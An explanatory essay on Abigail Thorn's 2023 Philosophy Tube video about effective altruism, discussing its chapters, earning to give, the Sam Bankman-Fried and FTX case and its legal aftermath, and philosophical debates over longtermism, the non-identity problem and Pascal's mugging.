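# Abigail Thorn's video "The Rich Have Their Own Ethics": how it was made and what it argues

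## How the video was made and how it introduces effective altruism

*The Rich Have Their Own Ethics* is a 42-minute video essay by Abigail Thorn about effective altruism, a movement and set of ideas for using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with one's money and time. Thorn published it on YouTube on 24 February 2023, three months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. She argues that effective altruism suits people who already have money and influence. She also has to explain the basics, because much of her audience had never heard of effective altruism.

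### The channel and the release

Thorn is an English actress and playwright with a philosophy degree from St Andrews. She started her YouTube channel, Philosophy Tube, in 2013, after university tuition fees in England tripled, to give away a philosophy degree. In the early episodes she talked to a camera about Descartes or Kant. In 2018 she moved to a studio with sets, costumes and make-up, and has since mixed lectures with acted scenes, usually from a left-wing point of view. The channel had about 1.3 million subscribers around the time of the effective altruism video.

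Thorn had already made videos on related subjects. The episode list on TheTVDB, an online database of series, includes an early video on how to choose between charities and another on whether we should save the planet for future generations. A later one is about whether people with money have a duty to aid those in poverty, and its blurb ends with the question of whether that is "a very bourgeois way of thinking anyway".

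The 2023 video came out first on Nebula, a subscription streaming service, and a few days later on YouTube. Its guest is F1nn5ter, an English streamer who built a following by cross-dressing on camera. His part seems to be small, since one YouTube commenter enjoyed that it is a normal Philosophy Tube episode he happens to be in. Thorn divided the video into an introduction and four chapters and linked a bibliography in the description.

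| Start | Chapter | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Intro | 2 min 23 s |
| 2:23 | What is Effective Altruism? | 5 min 4 s |
| 7:27 | Who is Sam Bankman-Fried? | 7 min 56 s |
| 15:23 | What is Longtermism? | 15 min 11 s |
| 30:34 | How Do We Change the World? | about 11 min |

Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better should be one of our main moral concerns today. A critic on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, complained that Thorn spent nearly a third of the video on longtermism and the FTX scandal. Going by the chapter times, she spent more than half on them (23 of 42 minutes), although part of the Bankman-Fried chapter is about how the movement makes decisions. The general introduction to effective altruism lasts five minutes.

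### The banking conference

Before that, Thorn addresses a room of bankers. A YouTube commenter called duckdudette describes her telling "a conference full of bankers to resign" while wearing platform shoes about six inches high. Another, lauren8135, mentions that the conference did not pay her. A third quotes a line about a Thorn in a parallel universe: "she doesn't have any integrity, but she does own a house."

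In Thorn's joke, people have to choose between having principles and having a house, so a banker who wants principles has to quit. Effective altruists had become known for recommending earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. On that view, the banker may do more good by staying at the bank. Thorn therefore contradicts one of the movement's best-known pieces of advice before she explains what the movement is.

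### From a shallow pond to Oxford

The idea goes back to "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", an essay that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972, when millions of refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, ranks it among the most influential works of philosophy ever written. The argument is short:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
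2. If we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving money, and most of what they would give up is trivial by comparison.
4. So they ought to give, and to give far more than they do.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second step, which Singer supports with an example. You walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. Wading in will ruin your clothes, but you obviously should do it. Singer argues that two differences between the pond and a famine do not matter. The first is distance, because a child's death is no less bad for happening far away. The second is the number of bystanders, because your duty to the child does not shrink when other people are also standing around the pond doing nothing. If both claims are right, much of what people call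 charity is a duty. Someone who wants to resist that conclusion has to explain why one of the differences does matter, or accept a weaker principle that leaves people more room for their own lives.

Arguments about effective altruism still tend to start with the pond thought experiment. Schliesser (2024) returned to it in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* after Bankman-Fried's sentencing set off a new round of attacks on the movement.

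Singer writes mostly about how much to give and says little about where the money should go. Two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, built a movement around that second question. MacAskill told the interview site Five Books that he arrived at Oxford as a graduate student planning to work on logic and language, but came to suspect that this was not morally justified. Reading Singer had "supercharged" his existing wish to do good. He then met Ord. MacAskill co-founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, in 2009, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2011. Liberties' *Money, Justice, and Effective Altruism* dates the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he and Ord founded, to 2012. The same essay traces the movement back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the more recent philosopher Derek Parfit. Singer also adopted the new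 name, and gave a lecture in Oxford called *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015).

Effective altruists use expected value to compare ways of spending money when the results are uncertain. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the products. Suppose a donor can fund one of two projects. The first will certainly save 10 lives, so its expected value is 10. The second has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving nobody, so its expected value is 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 20. A donor who goes by expected value alone picks the second, despite the 99% chance that it will save nobody. People disagree about whether this choice is reasonable. Thorn does not question this reasoning until the longtermism chapter.

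### What the first chapter shows

Viewers have highlighted three moments in Thorn's five-minute introduction. At 2:47 she mentions that Elon Musk recommended MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. At 3:20 she compares a fundraiser for a trans healthcare charity with a donation to a charity that distributes medicine for trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. From 6:00 to 6:20 she points out that her viewers are not so different from the typical effective altruist.

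The Forum critic who logged these times disliked the first two, objecting that Musk is barely important to the movement, if at all, and that bringing him up manufactures a controversy. The objection has some merit. Viewers learn from a billionaire's endorsement who likes a book, which is useful in a video with "The Rich" in its title, but they learn nothing about how effective altruists reason.

The trachoma comparison is better teaching because it shows the movement's most characteristic habit, asking what else the same money could have done. Effective altruists often point out that the cost of training one guide dog in a rich country would treat a great many people for trachoma in poor ones. Thorn may well have used that example too, since a YouTube commenter refers to "the case of dogs vs blind poor people". By comparing trachoma treatment with trans healthcare, she made the question uncomfortable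 for her own audience and for her guest. F1nn5ter had announced plans for a large donation in December 2022, and the following May he and a friend gave 50,000 US dollars to a private provider of trans healthcare.

The critic thought the comparison came dangerously close to suggesting that effective altruists oppose LGBT activism, and replied that about 20% of respondents to the movement's 2020 survey were not straight. That figure is evidence against hostility, but the criticism implied by the comparison doesn't depend on hostility. A donor with no prejudice could still conclude that the trachoma charity does more good per pound, and so give nothing to the trans charity.

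Even this critic laughed and agreed that the two audiences are alike. More than 70% of respondents to the 2019 survey placed themselves on the left or centre-left.

### What it leaves out

Several Forum members complained that the introduction hardly mentions animal welfare, which one of them called one of the movement's three big cause areas. Thorn had made a video years earlier on the moral case for vegetarianism, so scope is a likelier explanation than unfamiliarity with the topic. Another member granted that poverty and longtermism fit better with a discussion of crypto and influence. That is true, but it is also a problem, because farmed animals have no money or influence, and people who spend their careers on them don't fit easily into the picture Thorn goes on to draw.

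The critic with the timestamps also missed two of the movement's working ideas. One is cause neutrality, which means choosing a cause by how much good you can do there and setting aside your personal attachment to it. The other is a test for comparing causes by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. Both are standard fare in introductions to the subject. The podcast interview *Eve McCormick on Effective Altruism*, from Hear This Idea, covers the test alongside the evaluation of charities and the range of causes. The test multiplies three quantities:

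$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra pound}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra pound}}$$

The first term on the right is scale, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. The middle units cancel, which leaves the good that one more pound does. An extra £1 million raises spending by 0.1% on a problem that already receives £1 billion, and by 10% on one that receives £10 million. If the two problems are equally large and tractable, the money does a hundred times more good on the more neglected one.

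This omission weakens Thorn's own example. A viewer who has seen only the trachoma comparison will think effective altruism is a search for the cheapest cure. If they knew the test, they could at least have argued for the trans healthcare fundraiser in the movement's own terms, because few other donors pay for it, though whether that argument would succeed depends on the numbers.

### Was it even-handed?

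In a comment under the video, Thorn wrote that she had tried her best to keep the video "even-handed and educational". She ends it by declining to tell viewers whether to join the effective altruism movement, and describes her job as explaining "what the theory says and why people believe it".

Before the release, an EA Forum member reviewed Thorn's reading list and thought she would probably repeat her sources' mistakes, however careful she was. The member considered the balance of friendly and hostile sources fair and noted that the friendly ones were much longer. But the list covered most people and events through secondary sources, which the member described as mostly negative and often misleading. Reading the replies would usually help correct such errors, but the member said hardly any existed outside blogs and the Forum itself, where Thorn did not seem to be looking.

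The prediction was partly right, since viewers did object to a claim Thorn quoted from another critic in the last chapter. But she did more than pass on hostile sources. She had also read the movement's own books, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Ord's *The Precipice*, and by one viewer's count she said at least twice that Émile Torres, one of longtermism's fiercest critics, had gone too far or been unfair.

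Most of the reactions on the Forum were favorable. The first member to report on the video after watching it on Nebula found it "reasonably evenhanded" and unusually truth-seeking for entertainment. Another member, in *Some Reflections on Philosophy Tube's "The Rich Have Their Own Ethics"*, thought the criticism was in good faith and generally well researched, but disputed several passages. lauren, in *lauren s shortform*, thought the video was far more accurate than a second left-wing video on the same subject. The critic who gave timestamps called it "a mixed bag" and feared that it would deepen the misunderstanding between effective altruists and the rest of the left. Someone else thought it started well but weakened after 35 minutes, and wished Thorn had talked to someone in the movement before finishing it.

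These judges were mostly effective altruists, or close to it. Their praise is some evidence that the video got its facts right, since they knew the material and had every reason to catch mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the video was fair overall, because some of them were already fans of the channel, and people who expect an attack are easily relieved by a mild one. They were also less likely to notice if Thorn had gone too easy on her subject. That complaint appears in the YouTube comments, where the user caseykoons quoted Thorn's remark that the hype around crypto is sometimes "pretty unrealistic", praised her for being so generous, and added that at other times it is a deliberate, predatory lie.

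## Sam Bankman-Fried and earning to give

In the early 2010s, William MacAskill was giving the career advice that Thorn's banking joke contradicts. Sam Bankman-Fried, the subject of Thorn's second chapter, became the most famous person to act on that advice.

### The case for staying at the bank

MacAskill argued for earning to give in careers talks, in a 2013 article for the news site Quartz, and in an academic paper the following year. The argument goes roughly like this:

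1. The good you do in a job is the difference between what happens if you take it and what happens if you don't.
2. Hospitals and charities usually have other decent applicants. If you turn the job down, someone else will do most of the same good.
3. The bank will fill its vacancy too, but your replacement there would probably give little away. Nearly all of your donations are therefore extra.
4. Money is flexible. A donor can pay for the most effective work anywhere in the world and switch when something better comes along, which is much harder for someone who has trained for one profession.
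5. So many people who could get a very well-paid job would do more good by taking it and donating than by working for a charity.

GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, has estimated that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. Take $5,000 as a round figure, and suppose a banker earns $250,000 and gives away half. For comparison, imagine a nurse who saves five lives a year in a job where the next applicant would have saved four. (The nurse's numbers are invented.) The difference each of them makes in a year is:

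$$\text{banker: } \frac{\$125{,}000}{\$5{,}000} = 25 \text{ lives} \qquad\qquad \text{nurse: } 5 - 4 = 1 \text{ life}$$

Much of that gap depends on the second step. If the hospital had no other applicant, the nurse would save five lives that would otherwise be lost, and the banker would save five times as many as the nurse rather than 25 times. The calculation also leaves out most of what nurses do, which is relieve pain and fear. A nurse who donates $5,000 a year doubles the total from one life to two.

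The banker's column also has no entry for harm done at work. In the academic paper, MacAskill responded by applying the replacement argument again, saying that a harmful bank would do most of the same damage if someone else had the job. This is the riskiest part of the case, since almost anyone in a harmful business can say the same. The argument also fails for a founder like Bankman-Fried, because nobody else was about to start his companies and run them as he did.

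Thorn seems to have explained all this fairly. *Some Reflections* calls her portrayal of earning to give "surprisingly accurate" and adds that the media often get the idea wrong.

### From a lunch to a bankruptcy

In a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill described how he met Bankman-Fried. MacAskill was touring universities for 80,000 Hours in 2012 when someone put him in touch with Bankman-Fried, a student active on a web forum about utilitarian ethics. They had lunch before one of MacAskill's talks in Boston. Six months later, at a vegan conference, Bankman-Fried told him he had an internship at Jane Street, a trading firm. This impressed MacAskill, who was used to people nodding along and then doing nothing.

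MacAskill's account of the lunch is more modest than the conversion story people often tell. Bankman-Fried had already taken part in online discussions of earning to give, and over lunch he was weighing it against politics and journalism. He also said his parents had raised him as a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their outcomes. The lunch may have tipped him towards finance, but he didn't get his ethics from it.

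MacAskill guesses that Bankman-Fried gave away about half his income while at Jane Street. Most of the money went to animal welfare, and some went to 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He then set up Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrency, and in 2019 he set up the FTX exchange. MacAskill says FTX was worth $40 billion at the end of 2021.

In late 2022 someone leaked Alameda's balance sheet, and worried customers tried to withdraw their deposits from FTX. A bank can fail in a rush like this because it lends deposits out, but an exchange is supposed to hold them, and Bankman-Fried had assured customers that FTX did. FTX couldn't pay because Alameda had been spending the deposits, and more than a million people were unable to get their money out.

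### The verdict and the appeals

When the video came out, Bankman-Fried had pleaded not guilty and was awaiting trial. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to Neumeister's Associated Press report, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026).

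That appeals court ruling came on 12 June 2026. Bankman-Fried had argued that the trial judge wrongly excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually have got their money back. According to ABC News in *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the judges replied that customers were victims of fraud from the moment he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it. The ruling matters for the ethics as well as the law because the court focused on whose money he was betting, although the defence had asked it to consider how the bets would turn out.

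He has also applied for a pardon. Grinstein (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried applies for pardon*, found the application in the Justice Department's database a few days before the appeal ruling. On 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to review the case, and the government had until 16 November to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). His lawyer told CNN that the victims did not lose money in the end, as quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026). As of early December 2026, he had neither a pardon nor a new trial.

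### What Thorn makes of the case

According to viewers, Thorn doesn't say that effective altruist philosophy directly caused the fraud, though one Forum member thought she insinuated that earning to give is a bad strategy because it leads to disasters like this one. Her main target seems to be the movement's leaders, who she argues ignored both their critics and what was happening in their own community. Near the end of the video, she adds that the movement's wish for influence may have made it an "easy mark" for bad actors in crypto.

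From 12:22 to 14:40 she discusses the movement's lack of democracy, quoting a Forum post by Carla Zoe Cremer. The Forum critic who disliked much of the video praised this passage and said the subject gets far too little discussion.

Cremer was a researcher at Oxford. In December 2021 she and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge, published a paper on the study of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. They argued that a small and unrepresentative group had too much say over what counts as such a risk and what to do about it. In a Forum post about the paper, Cremer wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators in arguments over whether to publish it, partly because colleagues feared that funders would take offence. She asked the movement to:

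- break up its big funding bodies and rely less on technology billionaires
- protect whistleblowers and pay for critical work
- let members control some of the funding from the bottom up
- open up its funding decisions and its leaders' private forum
- stop glorifying individual thinkers

Cremer wrote this eleven months before FTX collapsed, when Bankman-Fried was about to become one of the movement's largest funders. So Thorn is right that someone had described the weakness in advance. But Cremer had not predicted a fraud, and most of her reforms would not have uncovered one. Members voting on grants would have known no more about Alameda's accounts than the leaders did. Protection for whistleblowers might have helped, because some people did know something.

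### Who had been warned?

Early on, several Alameda staff told Bankman-Fried that either he had to leave or they would. They thought he was reckless, had no interest in management, and preferred doubling down to accepting a lower return. He stayed and they left. MacAskill told Greenberg that he took no side, although he was mostly in touch with the people who left. In hindsight, he says the episode foreshadowed what happened later.

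Less than three weeks after Thorn's video came out, *Time* magazine reported that people had been warning leaders of the movement about Bankman-Fried since 2018. The report is better evidence for her claim than any she could have had at the time.

MacAskill argues in his defence that the critics themselves seemed to change their minds. By 2021 some of the people who had left were trading on FTX, and one kept most of his life savings there. An investor who had pulled his money out during the dispute later congratulated Nick Beckstead on becoming head of Bankman-Fried's foundation. Leading investment firms had put money into FTX, and people assumed that those firms had checked it. This makes the leaders' mistake easier to understand, but someone who had been told that Bankman-Fried was reckless could still have asked for more evidence than other people's confidence before building a funding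 programme around him.

When MacAskill contacted Bankman-Fried in early 2021, he wanted to know whether Bankman-Fried still meant to give his money away now that he was so rich. MacAskill had met plenty of wealthy people who talked about giving and never did it. He doesn't describe any comparable effort to find out how Bankman-Fried had made the money. By January 2022 MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the foundation, which planned to give away about $100 million within a year and billions later. He objected to calling it the FTX Foundation because he thought it unwise to tie a charity to a crypto company, and the branch he advised became the Future Fund.

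This supports Thorn's "easy mark" claim up to a point. People who badly want money for good causes will worry about losing the donor, and they have little reason to look for bad news. But FTX also deceived professional investors, who had more access to its books and weren't trying to fund good causes, so a wish for influence can't be the whole explanation. Bankman-Fried had also been around effective altruism since he was a student and was donating to its organisations years before he was rich, which probably made him harder to suspect than the opportunistic stranger that "easy mark" suggests.

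### From one donor to a whole ethics

Bankman-Fried's case is very weak statistical evidence that earning to give makes people more likely to steal. He is one man, and we know about him because he committed an enormous fraud. To show such an effect, a critic would have to compare people who earn to give with similar people in finance who don't, and nobody seems to have done this.

A better argument is that something in the ethics may have pushed Bankman-Fried towards the behaviour that ruined FTX, most plausibly its attitude to risk. For most people a second million dollars is worth less than the first, so they turn down bets that could cost them everything. Someone who plans to give the money away can reason that the second million will save about as many lives as the first. On this reasoning, the donor should accept much bigger risks, as long as the expected value is positive.

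Bankman-Fried took this further than almost anyone. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, and to keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The staff who left Alameda had complained about a similar willingness to keep raising the stakes.

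So the ethics did give Bankman-Fried a reason to gamble, but no good reason to gamble with customers' deposits. A careful expected value calculation would have counted the harm to those customers, as well as the damage to every cause he supported if he were caught. Before the collapse, MacAskill had written in *What We Owe the Future* that calculations which justify harming people for the greater good are almost never right in practice. It is also unclear how far Bankman-Fried believed in the ethics he professed. Days after FTX went bankrupt, he agreed in messages to a Vox reporter that much of his talk about ethics had been a front.

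Defenders of the movement also point out that 80,000 Hours had for years advised readers against taking seriously harmful jobs, even when the good they could do with the money seemed to outweigh the harm. This is a fair reply to the claim that effective altruists recommended fraud, but it doesn't answer Thorn's complaint about leadership, because a rule against harmful work is only useful if somebody checks whether the work is harmful. 80,000 Hours had Bankman-Fried on its podcast in April 2022 as a model of ambitious giving.

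Another reply is that the movement had already become less keen on earning to give. 80,000 Hours said in 2015 that it expected the right share of people doing it to be under 20%, and thought it was too popular among its readers. One Forum member was sad to learn this from the discussion of Thorn's video, because they knew many people who had joined after 2015 and were "still mainly told about" earning to give, even by other effective altruists. That is only one person's acquaintances, but it fits the way famous ideas keep spreading after the people who proposed them have corrected them.

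The number of people who earn to give also doesn't measure what Thorn is worried about. Bankman-Fried's foundation planned to spend $100 million in a year, as much as 5,000 people giving $20,000 each. Even if hardly anyone earns to give, one person who succeeds at it can make their money and judgement central to the whole movement.

### MacAskill's explanation and the reforms

MacAskill told Greenberg that Bankman-Fried "got corrupted by his own success". He thought Alameda should have failed early on, and that its recovery fed an arrogance he noticed more and more during 2022. He also drew on *Why They Do It*, Eugene Soltes's book about white-collar criminals, for the idea that most fraudsters never weigh up the pros and cons and don't think of their actions as fraud. If that is true of Bankman-Fried, he didn't reason his way into the crime from utilitarian premises.

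This is plausible, but also convenient for someone who helped to popularise earning to give. Success can't explain everything, since Bankman-Fried's colleagues were calling him reckless when Alameda was losing money.

The largest change in governance came at Effective Ventures, the legal umbrella over the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. It hired a law firm to investigate its links with FTX, and the firm found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures agreed to pay the FTX estate about $27 million, the amount it had received from FTX in 2022. MacAskill and Beckstead left its boards. In December 2023 it announced that it would turn its projects into independent organisations and close down.

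Splitting up the umbrella organisation means that one small board is no longer responsible for so many of the movement's best-known organisations, which partly achieves what Cremer wanted. But the split gave ordinary members no vote on how to spend the money. Cremer had also asked the movement to rely less on technology billionaires, but without the Future Fund it at first depended even more on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

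## The argument about future people

The Future Fund paid for longtermist projects, and MacAskill was advising it when he published *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022. The longest chapter of Thorn's video is about that book and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

### MacAskill's case for longtermism

MacAskill set out his argument in an August 2022 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. In steps, it goes like this:

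1. People who will live in the future matter morally.
2. There could be an enormous number of them.
3. We can affect how well their lives go, and whether they live at all.
4. So positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

For the first step, MacAskill asks you to imagine dropping some glass on a hiking trail. You have as much reason to pick it up if someone will cut themselves on it in 100 years as if someone will next week. Singer had argued that distance in space makes no moral difference, and MacAskill says the same about distance in time.

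The second step involves very large numbers. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years. MacAskill estimates that if we last as long as a typical mammal species, about 1,000 people will live in the future for every person alive now. *The Weight of Forever*, Wolfendale's review of the book, describes pages of icons, with each icon representing a billion people. MacAskill says he would need 20,000 such pages to show the Earth's population over the next 500 million years.

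On the third step, MacAskill thinks we can prevent extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, and improve the values that guide later societies. His practical examples include screening wastewater for new viruses.

Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, points out that the conclusion doesn't follow. Philosophers matter too, there could be many of them, and we can improve their lives, but nobody thinks this makes philosophers a key moral priority. MacAskill needs a further premise, that work on the long term does more good than the alternatives. MacAskill also asks for less than his critics often assume. He guesses that society spends about 0.1% of its resources on safeguarding the long term, and told 80,000 Hours that 1% would make him "a very happy man". He uses the name "strong longtermism" only for the view that the long term matters most of all, which he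 is less willing to defend in public.

Plant also doubts that anyone has ever steered the distant future on purpose. MacAskill's main historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant replies that even if they brought it forward by 300 years, that is very short on the timescale of MacAskill's book, which is subtitled "A Million-Year View". This is a good objection to long-range plans for improving values, but it has less force against preventing extinction, because extinction is permanent without anyone maintaining it.

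### Why Thorn prefers *The Precipice*

According to viewers, Thorn thinks Ord's *The Precipice* is better than MacAskill's book. She finds MacAskill's discussion of the risks of artificial intelligence thin and faults him for saying almost nothing about reproductive rights. A Forum member who agrees called *The Precipice* more detailed and more persuasive, though drier.

Ord writes about existential risk, so he spends much more time on how things could go wrong. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 6. He attributes most of that risk to AI (1 in 10) and engineered pandemics (1 in 30). He gives nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each.

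Ord also gives several reasons to care about these risks. A catastrophe would be terrible for people alive now, and it would waste what earlier generations struggled to pass on. A reader who distrusts calculations about trillions of future people can accept those reasons and most of his recommendations.

### How catching a bus changes who is born

Judging by a viewer's reply in the comments, Thorn uses a bus to explain the non-identity problem. Suppose a bus driver waits a few seconds for you. Everyone on board gets home slightly later. For a few of them, this changes when they conceive a child, so a different sperm reaches the egg and a different child is born. That child grows up and delays other buses, with the same effect.

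People live for about 30,000 days and have about two children, so the chance that a given passenger conceives a child on a given day is around 1 in 15,000. If you delay 30 passengers on each of 250 working days a year, you affect 7,500 passenger-days a year. By this rough estimate, you should expect to have changed one conception after two years, before counting any knock-on effects.

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, drew out the moral consequences. In one of his cases, a community chooses to use up its natural resources. People are slightly better off for two centuries, and then life gets much worse. But conserving the resources would have changed when people conceived their children, and eventually everyone alive would have been someone else. The people who suffer from the shortage would never have existed under the other policy. If their lives are still worth living, the policy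 wasn't worse for them. Three plausible claims therefore conflict:

- An act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody.
- Using up the resources is worse for nobody.
- Using up the resources is wrong.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, philosophers have most often given up the first claim. Many of them say that what matters is total wellbeing, whoever gets it. MacAskill ends up close to this "total view". Its best-known problem is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a big enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit later proposed, in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles* (2017), counting existence as a benefit to the person who gets it. Philosophers dispute whether that makes sense, since someone who never exists can't miss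 out.

The viewer who mentioned the bus, mdansbyjr, thought the problem cancels itself out, because *not* catching the bus also changes who is born. That is right about buses, since you have no idea which choice leads to happier children and can ignore the effect. But using up a planet's resources predictably leaves later people worse off, whoever they are, and no opposite effect cancels that out.

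The problem also damages the third step of MacAskill's argument. As Plant says, if a policy means that Bob is born instead of Angela, it hasn't improved either of their lives. MacAskill has to claim instead that the result is better for the world, which is much more controversial than saying that people should pick up broken glass.

### Can you wrong someone who doesn't exist yet?

Thorn seems to reject the argument for a different reason. The Forum member who first watched the video on Nebula paraphrased her as saying that morality is about how we deal with each other, not about our effects on future people, because they don't exist. If that is right, the argument fails at its first step.

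Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* gives the standard answer to the objection that we can't wrong future people because they don't exist yet. A lazy technician doesn't check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later it leaks, killing and injuring thousands of people. None of them existed when he skipped the check, but he clearly did something wrong, and they are the people he wronged.

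This answer refutes the view in the paraphrase, but someone with Thorn's outlook could still hold a narrower one, that we have duties to whoever will be alive but no duty to make sure that anyone is. In Parfit's example, the same people are born whether or not the technician checks the tank, whereas extinction would mean that future people never exist. Plant asks whether we can harm James Bond, and suggests that people who might never exist may not count in the way that people overseas do.

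MacAskill argues against the view that creating a happy person is neither better nor worse than creating nobody. He imagines a woman with a vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will suffer from migraines. If she takes supplements first, she will have a different child who won't have migraines. On this view, having either child is as good as having no child, so the two options must be equally good, but waiting is obviously better.

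The weak point is the step from "neither better nor worse" to "as good as". A career as a violinist may be neither better nor worse than one as a surgeon, and that may still be true if the surgeon's salary goes up by £100. It doesn't follow that the raise is worthless. Some comparisons are too rough for small improvements to settle, and the comparison between creating a person and not creating one may be like this. Wolfendale is also suspicious of MacAskill's argument, and Plant notes that many philosophers still think the neutral view is roughly right.

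But even on the narrower view, we have strong reasons to prevent extinction, because it would kill everyone alive. If Ord's 1 in 6 risk were entirely a risk of extinction, the expected number of deaths among today's 8 billion people would be about 1.3 billion. Thorn's reported position is therefore a much better objection to MacAskill's theory than to spending money on pandemic prevention.

### Super Hitler

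Thorn uses Pascal's mugging to show where expected value reasoning can lead. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a fantastic reward tomorrow. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can name a reward big enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

In Thorn's version, the payoff is preventing the birth of "Super Hitler", who would doom the future. The chance of success is one in a trillion, and more than a trillion future lives are at stake. With exactly a trillion, the expected value is:

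$$10^{-12} \times 10^{12} = 1 \text{ life}$$

So this absurd project is worth as much as saving one person for certain, and far more if you assume there will be more people in the future. The last column of the table below uses the earlier figure of $5,000 to save a life through a good charity.

| Future lives at stake | Expected lives saved | Price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1 | $5,000 |
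| 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | $5 million |
| 10⁴² | 10³⁰ | $5 × 10³³ |

The evidence about Super Hitler is the same in every row. *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* makes the same complaint about longtermism itself, that its supporters can protect their conclusion from criticism by choosing how many future generations to assume.

You could avoid the problem by ignoring very small probabilities. But with a trillion independent one-in-a-trillion chances, there is a 63% chance that at least one happens, so a society whose members all ignored them could ignore something likely. You could also limit the value of any outcome, but then additional lives eventually count for almost nothing. According to one viewer's summary, MacAskill sets the problem aside, while Thorn explores it further.

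### Which probability is tiny?

*Some Reflections* replies that longtermists aren't relying on tiny probabilities, since Ord puts the risk at 1 in 6. A commenter who admitted not having watched the video thought this missed the point. The commenter doubted that the future is likely to be vast, with humans colonising the galaxy and filling it with digital minds, and a high risk of extinction makes such a future less likely.

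The commenter's argument is strong. A population of 10 billion with 80-year lives would mean 12.5 billion lives per century. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 6 every century, we could expect to survive about five more centuries and have about 60 billion descendants, far fewer than Thorn's trillion. If the risk fell to 1 in 1,000 after this century, the expected number would be about 10 trillion. So longtermists who think the danger is high also need to think it is temporary, as Ord does.

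But this doesn't seem to be Thorn's argument. According to *Some Reflections*, she doesn't discuss whether a big future is plausible, and her example gets much of its force from the minuscule chance that you would prevent Super Hitler's birth. A trillion future lives isn't an extravagant assumption. *Some Reflections* calculates that a population of 10 billion would reach that total in 800 years. The correct figure is 8,000 years, which is still short for a species.

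On this reading, the 1 in 6 reply also fails, because Ord is estimating the chance of a catastrophe, while the mugger's number is the chance that *you* prevent one, which is far smaller. A better reply is that small contributions can add up. If a million people together reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each reduces it by about 1 in 100 million on average. That saves 80 expected lives per person, even counting only the 8 billion people alive today. Unlike with Super Hitler, we can sometimes check whether the work is useful, for example by counting the asteroids astronomers have tracked.

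We can't check the results of much longtermist work. Another commenter under the same post asked why an intervention's unintended consequences wouldn't outweigh the intended ones, and gave the example of promoting democracy in places that then become less stable. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves discussed a similar problem in a 2020 EA Global talk, *Evidence, cluelessness and the long term*. Evidence about a project usually covers only its immediate effects, which may be a small part of its total effects. That might be a reason to study the long term or to think we can't plan for it.

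### Reproductive rights

Thorn complained that *What We Owe the Future* has "almost zero discussion of reproductive rights" and said you could tell a man wrote it. She said that if she had written a book about duties to unborn people, she would have started it with a warning in 72-point type not to use it to criminalise abortion.

On page 188, MacAskill calls having children "a deeply personal choice" and says governments shouldn't restrict reproductive rights by "limiting access to contraception or banning abortion". Thorn's "almost zero" is fair, since this is a short passage in a long book. But *Some Reflections* describes coming away from the video thinking that MacAskill didn't care about the issue, then being annoyed to find that he had written nearly what Thorn wanted.

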